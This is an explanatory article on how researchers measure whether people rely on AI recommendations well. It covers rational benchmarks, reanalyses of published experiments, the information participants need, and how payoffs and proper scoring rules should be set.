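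When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, they used the upper bound for their main results and then checked that their conclusions held with grouped signals. The check matters because using the upper bound alone means counting unavoidable mistakes as discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues (2025) train a predictive model to estimate the probability of each state from the signal, and the agent acts on that estimate. The model can use details that sorting signals into a handful of groups would discard. They recommend cross-validating the model and checking its calibration, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The agent treats the model's probabilities as its posterior, so a model that is overconfident about the AI will lead the agent to follow bad advice. They compare results from linear regression, gradient boosting and neural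 networks to see how much the results depend on the choice of model.

All of these estimates vary with the sample, and the 2024 framework uses bootstrapping to estimate by how much. This means drawing new samples from the 4,000 observations, repeating every calculation on each one, and reporting the spread of the results. The spread reflects only chance variation, so a narrow interval can be misleading. For example, if every signal is unique, the upper bound will be too high in every new sample. Observations from the same person or about the same defendant also tend to be similar, so resampling them as if they were independent can make the interval too narrow.

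### Can anyone beat the benchmark?

Guo and colleagues state that no participant in the experiment can have a higher expected payoff than the rational benchmark. This follows from the definition if participants choose only between the two recommendations and have the same information as the agent, but real participants sometimes have more options or more information.

Suppose that on a certain kind of multiple-choice question with four answers, when a person picks A and the AI picks B, A is right 20% of the time, B 30% and C 45%. The agent has to choose between A and B, so it can be right at most 30% of the time. A participant who has learned to recognise these questions can answer C and be right 45% of the time.

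This can also happen with only two possible answers. Suppose the doctor and the AI agree about another 100 X-rays, and 10 of these come from an old machine whose images mislead them both, so that their shared answer is right only 30% of the time. Someone who knows about the machine can overrule both and expect to get 7 of the 10 right instead of 3. The agent can't, because in the derived choice it has to follow either the doctor or the AI. Berger and colleagues make the same simplification by assuming that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. This is probably harmless in most experiments, since few people would abandon an answer the AI has just supported, but it means the benchmark isn't a strict upper limit.

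Averaging causes more trouble when people report probabilities. Suppose a report of $p$ earns $1 - (p - \theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The person says 30%, the AI says 70%, and in cases like this the event happens half the time. Either report earns 0.71 on average, while the midpoint of 50% earns 0.75, so a participant who averages the two does better than an agent who has to choose one.

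Averaging two estimates isn't always best. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), Larrick and Soll showed that the average beats an estimate picked at random if the truth lies between the two, and otherwise does equally well. But the rational agent doesn't pick at random. If the reports are 30% and 70%, averaging beats the better one only when the true chance is between 40% and 60%. If the true chance is 35%, an agent who knows this will choose the report of 30% and do better than someone who averages.

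The 2025 framework lets the agent take any action available in the original task, using the case details and both answers. Its benchmark is therefore at least as high as the one for the derived choice, and it covers third answers and averages. However, the reliance level no longer describes everything the agent does. A report of 50% follows neither the person nor the AI, so it doesn't fit a measure of how often people follow the AI.

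A participant may also know things that the first answer doesn't show. Suppose the doctor has met some of the patients and is sure of the answer for 10 of the 30 blurred images. The doctor is right about 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 20, which fits the 40% accuracy in the original table. The AI is right about 17 of those 20. If the doctor follows their own judgment when sure and the AI otherwise, they get 9 + 17 = 26 of the blurred images right, compared with 18 if they always follow the AI. This raises the best achievable score from 78 to 86. An agent who sees only the type of image and the doctor's yes or no can't use this strategy, because the answer looks the same whether the doctor is sure or guessing.

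In *Beyond Accuracy*, people decide whether to accept advice by comparing their own confidence with the AI's, so both are part of the signal. Researchers who want the benchmark to include what the person knew can ask for a confidence rating with the first answer and give it to the agent too. If they leave it out, the benchmark may be too low and the discrimination loss too small. A doctor who scored 78 would appear to have used the information perfectly but would actually be 8 points short.

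How much a confidence rating matters depends on where the confidence comes from. If it comes entirely from the image, an agent with the whole image already has the same information, and the rating adds nothing to the true benchmark. The rating may still improve the estimate if the researchers have sorted the images into a few broad groups. If the confidence comes from having met the patient, no analysis of the image can replace it. Somebody judging written profiles in an online experiment is less likely than a doctor in a hospital to have such private knowledge.

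A person's first answer may not reflect everything they can work out, even if they have no private knowledge. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger for people who made the second guess three weeks later. A participant who thinks again before the final decision may therefore add information that wasn't in the first answer.

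Practice can remove this effect. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks, from 50 to 100, were on a screen over 60 trials. Averaging a person's own responses improved accuracy at first. But after 12 practice trials with feedback, people became much more accurate, and their responses varied so little that averaging them no longer helped. An experienced radiologist's second look might likewise add little to the first, although a yes-or-no answer would still leave out how sure they were.

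## What did the benchmark show about published experiments?

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three earlier experiments, in which people spotted fake hotel reviews, answered law-school admission questions, and predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The fullest account is in a preprint version of their paper, *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so they are evidence about people working with much older AI systems than today's.

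### An AI that left people little to add

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the fakes. The AI was a simple classifier that adds up weights for the words in a review, and it classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each version of the interface was tested with 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for each correct answer.

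| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that showing workers the AI's prediction helped a great deal, and that explaining the prediction helped about as much as stating the AI's accuracy. In the reanalysis, every group did worse than if it had always followed the AI, and the benchmark was only slightly better than always following the AI. Even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from the workers' own opinions, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

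A rough calculation shows the sizes involved. Unaided workers did about as well as a coin flip, so suppose their first answers were coin flips, and that they kept any answer the AI agreed with. Workers who saw the heatmap ended up agreeing with the AI on 78.7% of reviews, which would mean following it in about 57% of disagreements. Their losses then depend on how much anyone could have known about the AI's mistakes:

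| Points per 100 reviews | Nobody can foresee the AI's mistakes | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Best score at the workers' reliance level | 71.2 | 78.7 |
| Actual score | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Reliance loss | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Discrimination loss | −1.3 | 6.2 |

Most of the shortfall in both columns is reliance loss, because the workers rejected the AI far too often. The discrimination loss is more doubtful, because with perfect hindsight even a human flipping a coin seems to add 6.5 points to what the AI can do alone, since some lucky guesses fall on the AI's mistakes. The small negative number in the other column means that the workers did slightly better than random overriding would, through either real clues or luck.

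Guo and colleagues also compare the heatmap with the statement that the AI was 87% accurate. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. The researchers suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the AI was the better judge.

That explanation seems doubtful, since one accuracy figure for all reviews can't show which predictions are wrong. The two groups were also only 2.1 points apart in accuracy, a difference that could easily arise by chance with 1,600 judgments in each. And when Lai and Tan falsely told other workers that the AI was only 50% accurate, those workers still did significantly better than workers who saw no accuracy figure. The advantage largely disappeared when workers were also told that this meant being right 5 times out of 10. So an accuracy figure may make people more willing to accept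 predictions without helping them much to judge when they should.

### A successful team, far below the benchmark

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, wanted an AI that was not obviously better than its users. One of their tasks used 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The AI, a 2019 language model called RoBERTa with extra training on logic questions, got 65% right. Unaided people got 67% right in a pilot study.

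The main experiment had about 100 people in each group. Each person received 50 cents for taking part and 30 cents per correct answer, plus bonuses of \$1, \$2 and \$3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. One group worked alone. The other groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and three of them also saw an explanation. The explanation covered the AI's preferred answer in one group and its top two answers in another. In the third, it covered the second answer only when the AI was less confident. One of the researchers wrote the explanations with the help of a test-preparation book.

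All the assisted groups did better than both the AI and the people working alone. The group that saw only the answer and confidence was 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than the unaided group. Explanations produced no significant further gain. Explaining only the AI's preferred answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues took as a sign of over-reliance.

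The reanalysis found that these teams had covered only a small part of the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, even though they had achieved complementary performance, the usual definition of success. They followed the AI more often than the rational agent would, but this caused very little of their loss, almost all of which was discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations that show when the AI is likely to fail, rather than raising or lowering people's trust in general.

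One reason people could follow the AI too often and lose so little may be that, with four options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would disagree on about 53 of 100 questions. The AI would be right on 21.5 of those, the person on 23.5 and neither on the other 8. Following the AI on those 8 wouldn't affect the score, so a perfect chooser could follow it in anywhere from 41% to 55% of disagreements and get the same score.

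Another problem is that the measured reliance level is probably too high, so some of the apparent over-reliance may not be real. The framework assumes that participants answer each question before seeing the AI's answer, but the assisted participants never did. Guo and colleagues model the human's answer as a random draw from people's answers to that question, presumably using the unaided group. If the draw is B and the AI recommends C, a participant who answers C counts as having followed the AI, even if they would have chosen C anyway. The same problem applies to the hotel reviews.

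A current language model would presumably answer most of these questions correctly, so repeating the experiment with one would make it much more like the hotel-review study, where the baseline was high and people could add little.

### Better with probabilities than with yes or no?

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), laypeople read a defendant's demographic details, current charge and criminal history. They estimated the probability that the defendant would be re-arrested and also made a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the AI's prediction alongside the profile. The other group made their own predictions first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

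Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. They also found no fixed percentage above which people's probability estimates always led to a "yes" answer.

In the reanalysis, people scored much higher when they gave probabilities than when they gave yes-or-no answers. With the AI's help, their probabilities were also better than the human-only score, while their yes-or-no answers were about as good as those of people alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that people are better at the probability task.

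The scoring rule makes the first comparison unfair. Both tasks use $1 - (a - \theta)^2$, where $a$ is the answer and $\theta$ is 1 if police re-arrest the defendant and 0 if they don't. A yes-or-no answer therefore earns 1 or 0. But somebody who answers "50%" every time earns 0.75 without reading a single profile, and would have to be right three times out of four to earn as much by answering yes or no. More generally, a person who correctly believes that one outcome has probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, can expect

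$$1 - p(1-p) \text{ from reporting } p, \qquad p \text{ from naming the likelier outcome}.$$

The difference is $(1-p)^2$, which is never negative. At $p = 60\%$, the two scores are 0.76 and 0.60 for the same belief. A rational agent would also score higher with probabilities, so the higher raw score doesn't show that people are better at the task.

Comparing assisted people with unaided people on the same task avoids this problem, but an improvement can still show up in people's probabilities and not in their yes-or-no answers. Suppose the true chance of re-arrest is 60%, and a person moves from 40% to 48% after seeing the AI's higher estimate. Their expected score for the probability rises from 0.72 to about 0.75. Their yes-or-no answer probably stays "no", which has an expected score of 0.40 both times.

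The split between the two losses also fits this task poorly because it relies on modeling decisions as a choice between two recommendations, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may not suit continuous answers.

### How much of the loss could anyone have avoided?

The main results for all three experiments use the upper bound on the benchmark, which assumes that the outcome of every case can be known. This can exaggerate the total loss and can also make a problem with how often people follow the AI look like a problem with which cases they follow it in.

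Suppose an AI and a doctor disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 and the doctor in the other 40, but nothing about the cases shows who is right. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gets 60 right. If the doctor instead follows it in a random 60 cases, they get 36 + 16 = 52 right on average.

| Points per 100 disagreements | Using what anyone could know | Using the upper bound |
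|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60 | 100 |
| Best score at 60% reliance | 52 | 100 |
| Doctor's score | 52 | 52 |
| Reliance loss | 8 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 48 |

The right-hand column looks like the LSAT result, with almost no reliance loss and a large discrimination loss. No explanation could help the doctor, because nothing about the cases distinguishes the AI's mistakes, even though this pattern of losses would suggest giving better explanations. Telling the doctor to follow the AI every time would gain 8 points.

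Guo and colleagues repeated all three analyses with similar signals grouped together, which should give a lower bound on the benchmark. They report that all their conclusions held. For the hotel reviews, the benchmark was only slightly above the score for always following the AI. On the LSAT questions, the teams had considerable room to improve, and discrimination loss was much larger than reliance loss. With the re-arrest predictions, people beat the human-only score with their probabilities but not with their yes-or-no answers.

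In the main analysis of the re-arrest experiment, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction straight away. The appendix with the grouped signals describes the opposite result but says that it agrees with the main analysis. This may be a wording error, but until it is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence that making people predict first improves their reliance.

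The check may also be less strict than it sounds. Guo and colleagues describe a cross-validation that splits the experiment's data at random. In the LSAT data, about 100 people per group answered the same 20 questions, so a random split would put answers to every question in both parts. The agent could learn from the first part that the AI is wrong about question 7, then use that on question 7 in the second part. It could pass the test without learning anything that applied to new questions. Keeping whole questions out of the first part would prevent this.

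What counts as avoidable also differs between the tasks. The answer to an LSAT question follows from its text, so a perfect reasoner could always find it, and discrimination loss there mostly reflects how hard the questions are for people rather than bad luck. Re-arrest depends partly on events after the prediction. Hotel reviews are somewhere in between. As Lai and Tan point out, no reader could tell a genuine review from a fake one that copied it word for word.

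The LSAT conclusion has some support that doesn't depend on the rational agent. Bansal and colleagues compared the AI's answers with how unaided people did on each question. The AI got some questions wrong that most people found easy, and got others right that most people found hard. Participants who chose well between the AI's answer and their own could therefore have done much better. It's less clear how much of that improvement was possible for a participant who couldn't solve the hard questions and could judge the AI's answer only by its confidence and a short explanation.

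### Has anyone used the split since?

Separating the two losses doesn't seem to have become standard practice. Raees and Papangelis cite the framework in their 2026 review, but two experiments from 2025 report how often people accepted or rejected advice, without separating the losses.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025), one of these experiments, collected much of the necessary data. Participants made medical diagnoses without help and then with an AI's recommendations, so the researchers had the independent first judgments that the hotel-review and LSAT experiments lacked. They used these to calculate how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept their own correct answers. They could have separated the two losses if they had also estimated the best achievable score.

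*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) illustrates why the split is needed. The experiment tested two bonus schemes meant to make people think for themselves, and measured how often people accepted the AI's suggestion without attempting the problem. On problems where people and the AI were equally good, acceptance fell from 48.5% to 17.7% with one scheme and to 32.4% with the other. It also fell on problems where people were better, as intended, and on those where the AI was better, even though accepting its suggestion would have helped.

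Both schemes clearly lowered reliance, but acceptance rates alone don't show whether people also became better at choosing when to accept. That depends on how far acceptance fell on each kind of problem and how many points people lost for each wrong choice.

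## What must an experiment tell people before it can fault their reliance?

The rational agent in a reliance benchmark knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case, but participants know this only if the researchers tell them or they can work it out. Otherwise, a gap between their score and the benchmark may come from what the instructions left out.

Take an invented experiment on card payments. Participants approve or block each payment and earn one point for every correct decision, and an AI flags some payments as suspicious. Out of every 100 payments:

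| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Two thirds of the flagged payments are fraudulent, compared with about 5% of the rest. The rational agent blocks the flagged payments, approves the others and scores 88. Without the AI it would approve everything and score 80.

Suppose the instructions say that the AI flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 10% of genuine ones, but not how common fraud is. Nora, a participant, guesses that 5% of payments are fraudulent. If so, a flagged payment would have only a 30% chance of being fraudulent, so she approves every payment and scores 80. Another participant guesses that half of all payments are fraudulent, blocks the flagged ones and scores 88. Both participants reason correctly from wrong guesses, but the researchers would probably conclude that Nora trusts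 the AI too little and the other participant trusts it the right amount.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't attribute a loss like Nora's to bias. By their criterion, researchers can say that people decided badly only if a rational agent with the same information could have worked out the best decision. Otherwise, researchers can still report what people did.

### What participants need to know

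Before faulting participants' reliance on AI recommendations, researchers have to tell them the possible states, the available actions, and the payoff for each action in each state. Participants also need enough information to work out the probability of each state from the signal.

One way to provide this is for the researchers to tell Nora that one payment in five is fraudulent, which she can combine with the AI's hit rates using Bayes' rule. Or the AI could report the probability directly, such as by telling her that a payment is 67% likely to be fraudulent. She then doesn't need to know how common fraud is, and Hullman and colleagues warn that telling her anyway might confuse her.

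When the signal is complicated, such as a photograph or a long list of details, nobody can fully describe how it relates to the outcome. Researchers can instead show participants examples before the experiment starts, each with the case, the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The benchmark should then be what a rational agent could have learned from those examples, which may be less than the researchers know.

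The difference can be large when there are few examples. Suppose Nora learns about the AI only from 20 practice payments, five of them flagged. On average, two thirds of flagged payments are fraudulent, but there is about a 21% chance that at most two of these five are. In that case, an agent who had seen only the practice set would conclude that flagged payments are usually genuine and would approve them. For roughly one participant in five, the fair benchmark would be 80 instead of 88.

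Some experiments reveal the right answer after every decision, so participants can learn as they go. A rational agent would learn too, so its expected score changes over the session. Both learn very little from one case, and Hullman and colleagues note that these experiments usually need many trials if participants have no other source of information.

### Where the points go

Suppose the researchers now tell Nora everything, including that one payment in five is fraudulent. Hullman and colleagues list four steps at which she can still lose points, plus the possibility that she misunderstands the task.

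*Prior loss* comes from starting with the wrong beliefs. If Nora skims past the fraud rate and still assumes 5%, she approves everything and scores 80, as before. This time the researchers can fairly count the 8 points against her, because the instructions gave the correct rate.

*Receiver loss* comes from failing to get information from the signal. Perhaps the flags are small icons and Nora overlooks a quarter of them. Of the six flagged payments she misses, four are fraudulent and two are genuine. She approves all six and gets two right instead of four, so her score is 86.

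*Updating loss* comes from changing one's beliefs by the wrong amount. Nora knows the fraud rate and sees every flag, but when a payment is flagged, she raises her estimate of the chance of fraud from 20% to only 40%, instead of 67%. She therefore approves everything and scores 80. Some updating mistakes don't lower the score. If she mistook the 80% hit rate for the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent, she would be too confident, but she would still block the flagged payments and score 88.

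*Optimization loss* comes from choosing the wrong action given one's beliefs. Nora knows that flagged payments are probably fraudulent, but she is tired and approves a quarter of them out of habit, so she scores 86. Optimization loss also includes answers that don't reflect what the person had in mind, for instance because the response scale was confusing.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these losses. If Nora thinks she earns points only for stopping fraud, she will block every payment, which is sensible under those payoffs, and score 20.

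Reliance loss and discrimination loss describe which recommendations a person followed, and these categories describe why. Researchers often can't tell from Nora's decisions alone which category applies. She approves every payment whether she has the wrong fraud rate or updates too little, and she can approve the same six flagged payments because she overlooked the flags or because she was tired. Asking her how common she thinks fraud is, and how likely a flagged payment is to be fraudulent, would help separate the causes. But any test for one cause also assumes that she understood the task. Hullman and colleagues leave open exactly when researchers can estimate each loss separately.

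### How many experiments meet the criterion?

Hullman and colleagues applied their criterion to 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, drawn at random from an existing review. The review covered computer science conferences from 2018 to 2021, although three papers on their list are older. Seven of the experiments had no right answer to score against, because participants judged things like the fairness of an algorithm or the appeal of film recommendations. In all of the other 39, which did have a right answer, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

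| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 (18%) |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 (8%) |
| Impossible to tell from the paper | 4 (10%) |
| No | 25 (64%) |

Hullman and colleagues write that over 70% of the studies, at best, gave participants no chance to do well by the researchers' own standard. That figure counts the four unclear studies as failures. If all four had passed, the share would be 64%.

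The seven that passed include the law-school admission experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants saw the AI's confidence in each answer. Gagan Bansal was also first author on two of the others, so much of the good practice in the sample comes from a few researchers.

The exact numbers depend on judgment calls. Two of the authors each coded about half the studies, and they discussed the difficult cases. Jessica Hullman reported in a January 2024 blog post that 6 of 35 studies had passed in an earlier version of the paper. In the published version, 10 of 39 passed, which is still a low share.

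A study can also fail the criterion and still reach the right conclusion. In the payments experiment, blocking only the flagged payments is the best policy for anyone who estimates the fraud rate at between 11% and 82%. If nearly all participants' estimates were in that range, leaving the fraud rate out of the instructions would explain very few of their errors. Researchers who left something out of their instructions could do the same calculation for their own task, or ask new participants what they would assume.

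Nobody seems to have repeated the count on experiments published since 2021, but later papers report related problems. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how these experiments pay participants, notes that some papers don't describe the payment scheme at all. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, reports that fewer than 10% of the papers he had read made their data openly available, and that most authors he asked for data and materials never replied. This is one reader's experience rather than a systematic count, but missing materials would make it harder to tell what participants knew.

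### When the instructions are wrong or unequal

Some researchers give participants enough information to choose an action, but the information is wrong. Most often in the survey, researchers reported the AI's accuracy on held-out data, which is set aside during training, and then showed participants a selection of cases on which the AI did better or worse. Participants who also learn the right answers as they go will see results that contradict the reported accuracy.

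Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, describes an especially clear example from 2022. Rastogi and colleagues were studying anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first suggestion one sees. They told participants that their AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which this was true. The AI was 70.8% accurate on the full training data and only 58.3% accurate in the main task, where the researchers had deliberately reversed some of its predictions.

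Given the stated accuracy and the practice cases, following the AI was the sensible choice for a participant who would have been right 65% of the time alone. But always following it would have given that participant almost 7 fewer correct answers in every 100 than working alone. Rastogi and colleagues defended the mismatch between stated and actual accuracy as realistic, since an AI can be used on cases unlike those it was trained on. The design can therefore measure how much harm an inflated accuracy figure does, but, as Collins objects, it can't show that people were biased, because the researchers had given them good reason to trust the AI.

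An experiment is also at fault if it gives some groups more information than others and then compares their decisions as if they had faced the same problem. Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment is one of the three studies that gave enough information only in some conditions. It told one group the AI's accuracy but withheld that figure from the group that saw the heatmap. The heatmap group lost points by rejecting the AI too often, but without that figure they had little basis for deciding how often to follow it.

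Correct instructions help only if participants believe them. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the studies in their review used a simulated AI, with predictions made up by the researchers. These researchers set exactly how often the AI is wrong, so they could tell participants its true accuracy. But Collins points out that many online workers take part in such studies all day and learn from the debriefings that researchers have misled them. A rational agent with that experience would doubt a stated accuracy of 85%, even if it were true.

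### Is the criterion too strict?

One objection is that real users rarely know these probabilities. A bank clerk may never find out how common fraud is among the payments on her screen, so telling participants the rate seems to give them an easier job than hers. Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving out the rate changes what the experiment measures, because participants then do well only if their beliefs happen to match the frequencies the researchers chose.

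Not telling participants how common each kind of case is can be especially unfair to experts. An experienced clerk may know roughly how common fraud is at her bank, but researchers often include extra rare cases so that they have enough to study. Her knowledge would then mislead her, while a student who guessed "about half" would do well.

Researchers who want to account for what people already know can ask for an unaided answer first and treat it as part of the signal, as Guo and colleagues do. They can also tell a random half of the participants the fraud rate. The difference between the groups would show how much people lose by not knowing the rate, which would help a bank decide what to display. It would not show that the uninformed group reasoned badly.

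In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) accepts that people usually lack complete information but argues that researchers rarely know how incomplete a person's information is, so they use the fully informed agent as an upper limit. They can also calculate what an agent with less information would achieve.

Other researchers worry that spelling everything out makes a task artificial, because outside the laboratory people have to rely on their own goals and experience. Jessica Hullman argues in a 2023 post, *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, that vague instructions don't bring those goals back. A participant who approves an imaginary payment has no customer to keep or employer to answer to. If the researchers don't supply a goal, each participant has to invent one, and there is no reason to expect the resulting mix to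 resemble the goals of real clerks.

She also argues that clearer instructions matter even if people would behave the same way without them, because the instructions change how that behaviour should be judged. Nora's decision to approve every payment is reasonable if she has to guess the fraud rate and guesses 5%, but it is a mistake if the researchers have told her the rate is 20%.

An experiment can meet the criterion by giving full instructions and still not be useful. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people see election forecasts, choose whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. The simulation ignores their votes, but the instructions don't make this clear. If the researchers explained this and attached a small cost to voting, the best decision would obviously be not to vote, and only people who misunderstood the task would do so. The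 experiment would then measure confusion about the instructions instead of how people respond to forecasts.

A third objection is that many studies only aim to describe behaviour and so need no benchmark. Hullman and colleagues agree, provided the researchers don't call the behaviour flawed. An experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI can show that the AI raised accuracy, even if nobody told them the payoffs or the fraud rate.

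It is unclear whether an experiment needs a known right answer if it only aims to describe how people decide. In the comments on Hullman's 2023 post, a decision researcher named Fintan gave the example of asking people to rank CVs for a job. Nobody knows the right ranking, so researchers can't reward people for finding it, but Fintan thought the task could still reveal how people make hiring decisions. Hullman answered that watching recruiters fill a real vacancy would be good descriptive research. But she thinks it is unclear what the results describe if the same recruiters rank CVs in a laboratory with no stated goal.

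Fintan's other example is harder to dismiss. He asked people for the probability that the United Kingdom would leave the European Union by 2020, that Greece would, that both would, and that at least one would. For any two events, the sum of their separate probabilities must equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. The participants' answers reliably fitted this rule. If they hadn't, he could have called the answers inconsistent without knowing how likely either departure was or telling participants anything about those likelihoods.

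Researchers could test reliance on an AI in a similar way. Suppose Nora knows that each correct decision earns one point, says that a flagged payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, and blocks it anyway. Her choice is wrong by her own estimate, whether or not anyone told her the true fraud rate. Researchers can therefore find optimization loss without telling people the fraud rate, as long as they make the payoffs clear and ask people what they believe.

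## How should the payoffs in a reliance experiment be set?

Whether a choice counts as a mistake depends on the payoffs. Hullman and colleagues give the example of people who see a flight's details and an AI's prediction about delays, then decide whether to book. Their scores are:

| | On time | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Write $p$ for the chance of a delay. Booking has an expected score of $0.5(1-p) - p$, and declining has one of $-0.5(1-p) + 0.8p$. Booking is better when

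$$0.5 - 1.5p > -0.5 + 1.3p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{2.8} \approx 36\%.$$

Now suppose the researchers score accuracy instead, with one point for booking a flight that turns out to be on time or declining one that turns out to be late. The threshold moves to 50%, so the two rules disagree about every flight with a chance of delay between 36% and 50%. Take ten flights with a 40% chance, of which six are on time:

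| | Correct decisions | Total score under the flight payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Book all ten | 6 | −1.0 |
| Decline all ten | 4 | 0.2 |

An AI that picks the more likely outcome will predict that all ten flights will be on time. The rational agent still declines all ten under the flight payoffs but books all ten under accuracy scoring, so accuracy scoring makes anyone who declines them seem to rely on the AI too little.

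### Paying by one rule and judging by another

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should judge participants by the same scoring rule that determined their pay. The rule determines which beliefs make each action the best one. A participant paid by the flight payoffs who declines a flight has indicated only that they believe the chance of delay is above 36%. A researcher who then scores the choice for accuracy treats it as a prediction that the flight will be late.

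Hullman and colleagues' survey included 39 studies that had a right answer to score against. Only 7 of them used the same rule to pay participants and to score their answers. Another 25 did not, one did so in some of its experiments, and 6 gave too little detail to tell. At least 14 paid a flat reward, which gives participants no financial reason to prefer one answer to another. The coding table lists one of the 7 matching studies as paying a flat reward. By Hullman and colleagues' own reasoning, that rules out a match, so the true number may be 6. *Incentive-Tuning*, whose sample overlaps with theirs but runs to 2023, found that only 52 of 97 papers mentioned any bonus, and that researchers rarely explained how they had chosen its size.

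Some mismatches do little harm. The law-school admission experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one of the 25, paid extra for reaching certain levels of accuracy, while the analysis looked at accuracy itself. If the questions are unrelated, choosing the most likely answer to each one gives a participant the best chance of reaching any of those levels, so both rules favour the same answers.

A contest is more likely to distort behaviour. One experiment in the *Incentive-Tuning* review paid large bonuses only to the two participants who made the most virtual money. If most participants follow the AI, they will tie, so someone who wants to win may have to go against its advice even when it is probably right.

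*Incentive-Tuning* suggests that researchers could discourage blind reliance by rewarding correct answers in cases where the AI is wrong. If this were the only reward on a task with two possible answers, participants could earn the most by always contradicting the AI. If the AI is right in 16 of 20 cases, a participant who does this collects all four available bonuses but gets the other 16 cases wrong. Adding the bonus to ordinary pay for correct answers reduces this problem. But if the bonus doubles the pay for a correct answer when the AI is wrong, contradicting the AI still earns more on average than following it whenever the AI is less than two-thirds likely to be right.

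### Asking for probabilities

The two rules don't have to match if researchers ask participants for a probability and pay them with a *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to score higher by reporting something other than their true belief. Researchers can then evaluate the answers under a different payoff.

The rule that scored the re-arrest predictions, known as the quadratic rule, is an example. For a reported probability $r$ it pays $1 - (r - \theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is now 1 for a delay and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes that a flight has a 40% chance of delay and reports 40% expects

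$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.6^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2) = 0.76.$$

A rule that deducts the plain distance, $1 - |r - \theta|$, looks just as reasonable but isn't proper:

| Reported chance of delay | Expected score, quadratic rule | Expected score, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40% (true belief) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the second rule, the participant does best by reporting 0%. A researcher who took that answer as a sincere belief would conclude that the participant was very overconfident, when the payoffs had rewarded exaggeration.

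Once participants have a reason to report 40%, researchers can work out which choice that belief implies under any payoffs. It implies declining the flight under the original scores and booking it under accuracy scoring. Giving participants that reason requires a *strictly* proper scoring rule, under which the honest report is the only best one. Flat pay meets only the weaker definition of proper, because every report earns the same amount.

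Strictly proper rules can still give people little reason to be precise. In the table, reporting 50% instead of 40% lowers the expected score by only 0.01. If a perfect score on each flight earned 50 cents, that would be a loss of half a cent. Participants may also fail to understand the rule. *Incentive-Tuning* describes one study that paid by the quadratic rule, told participants that honest estimates would earn the most, and tested whether they had understood. Only 5 of the 97 papers discussed how they explained their payment scheme.

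A stated belief also doesn't show what someone would have chosen. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues reanalysed, participants' actual decisions scored higher than the decisions implied by their stated probabilities. Participants weren't paid for their stated probabilities, which were about a quantity less directly related to the decision, so the experiment isn't a fair test of proper scoring rules. But the result suggests that researchers who want to draw conclusions about both beliefs and decisions should ask participants for both.

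### Is it worth looking at the signal?

Even with matching rules, the pay may give participants too little reason to use the signal. Wu and colleagues propose a test that researchers can run before recruiting anyone. The researchers calculate how a rational participant would score without the signal and with it, then convert both scores into real pay. The difference in pay is the participant's incentive to use the signal.

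Their parking-lot example fails the test. The agent's expected score is −7.96 without information about the uncertainty in the forecast and −5.69 with it. If each decision pays \$1 plus one cent per point, these scores are worth 92.0 and 94.3 cents. Someone who never looks at the forecast gives up about 2.5% of their pay.

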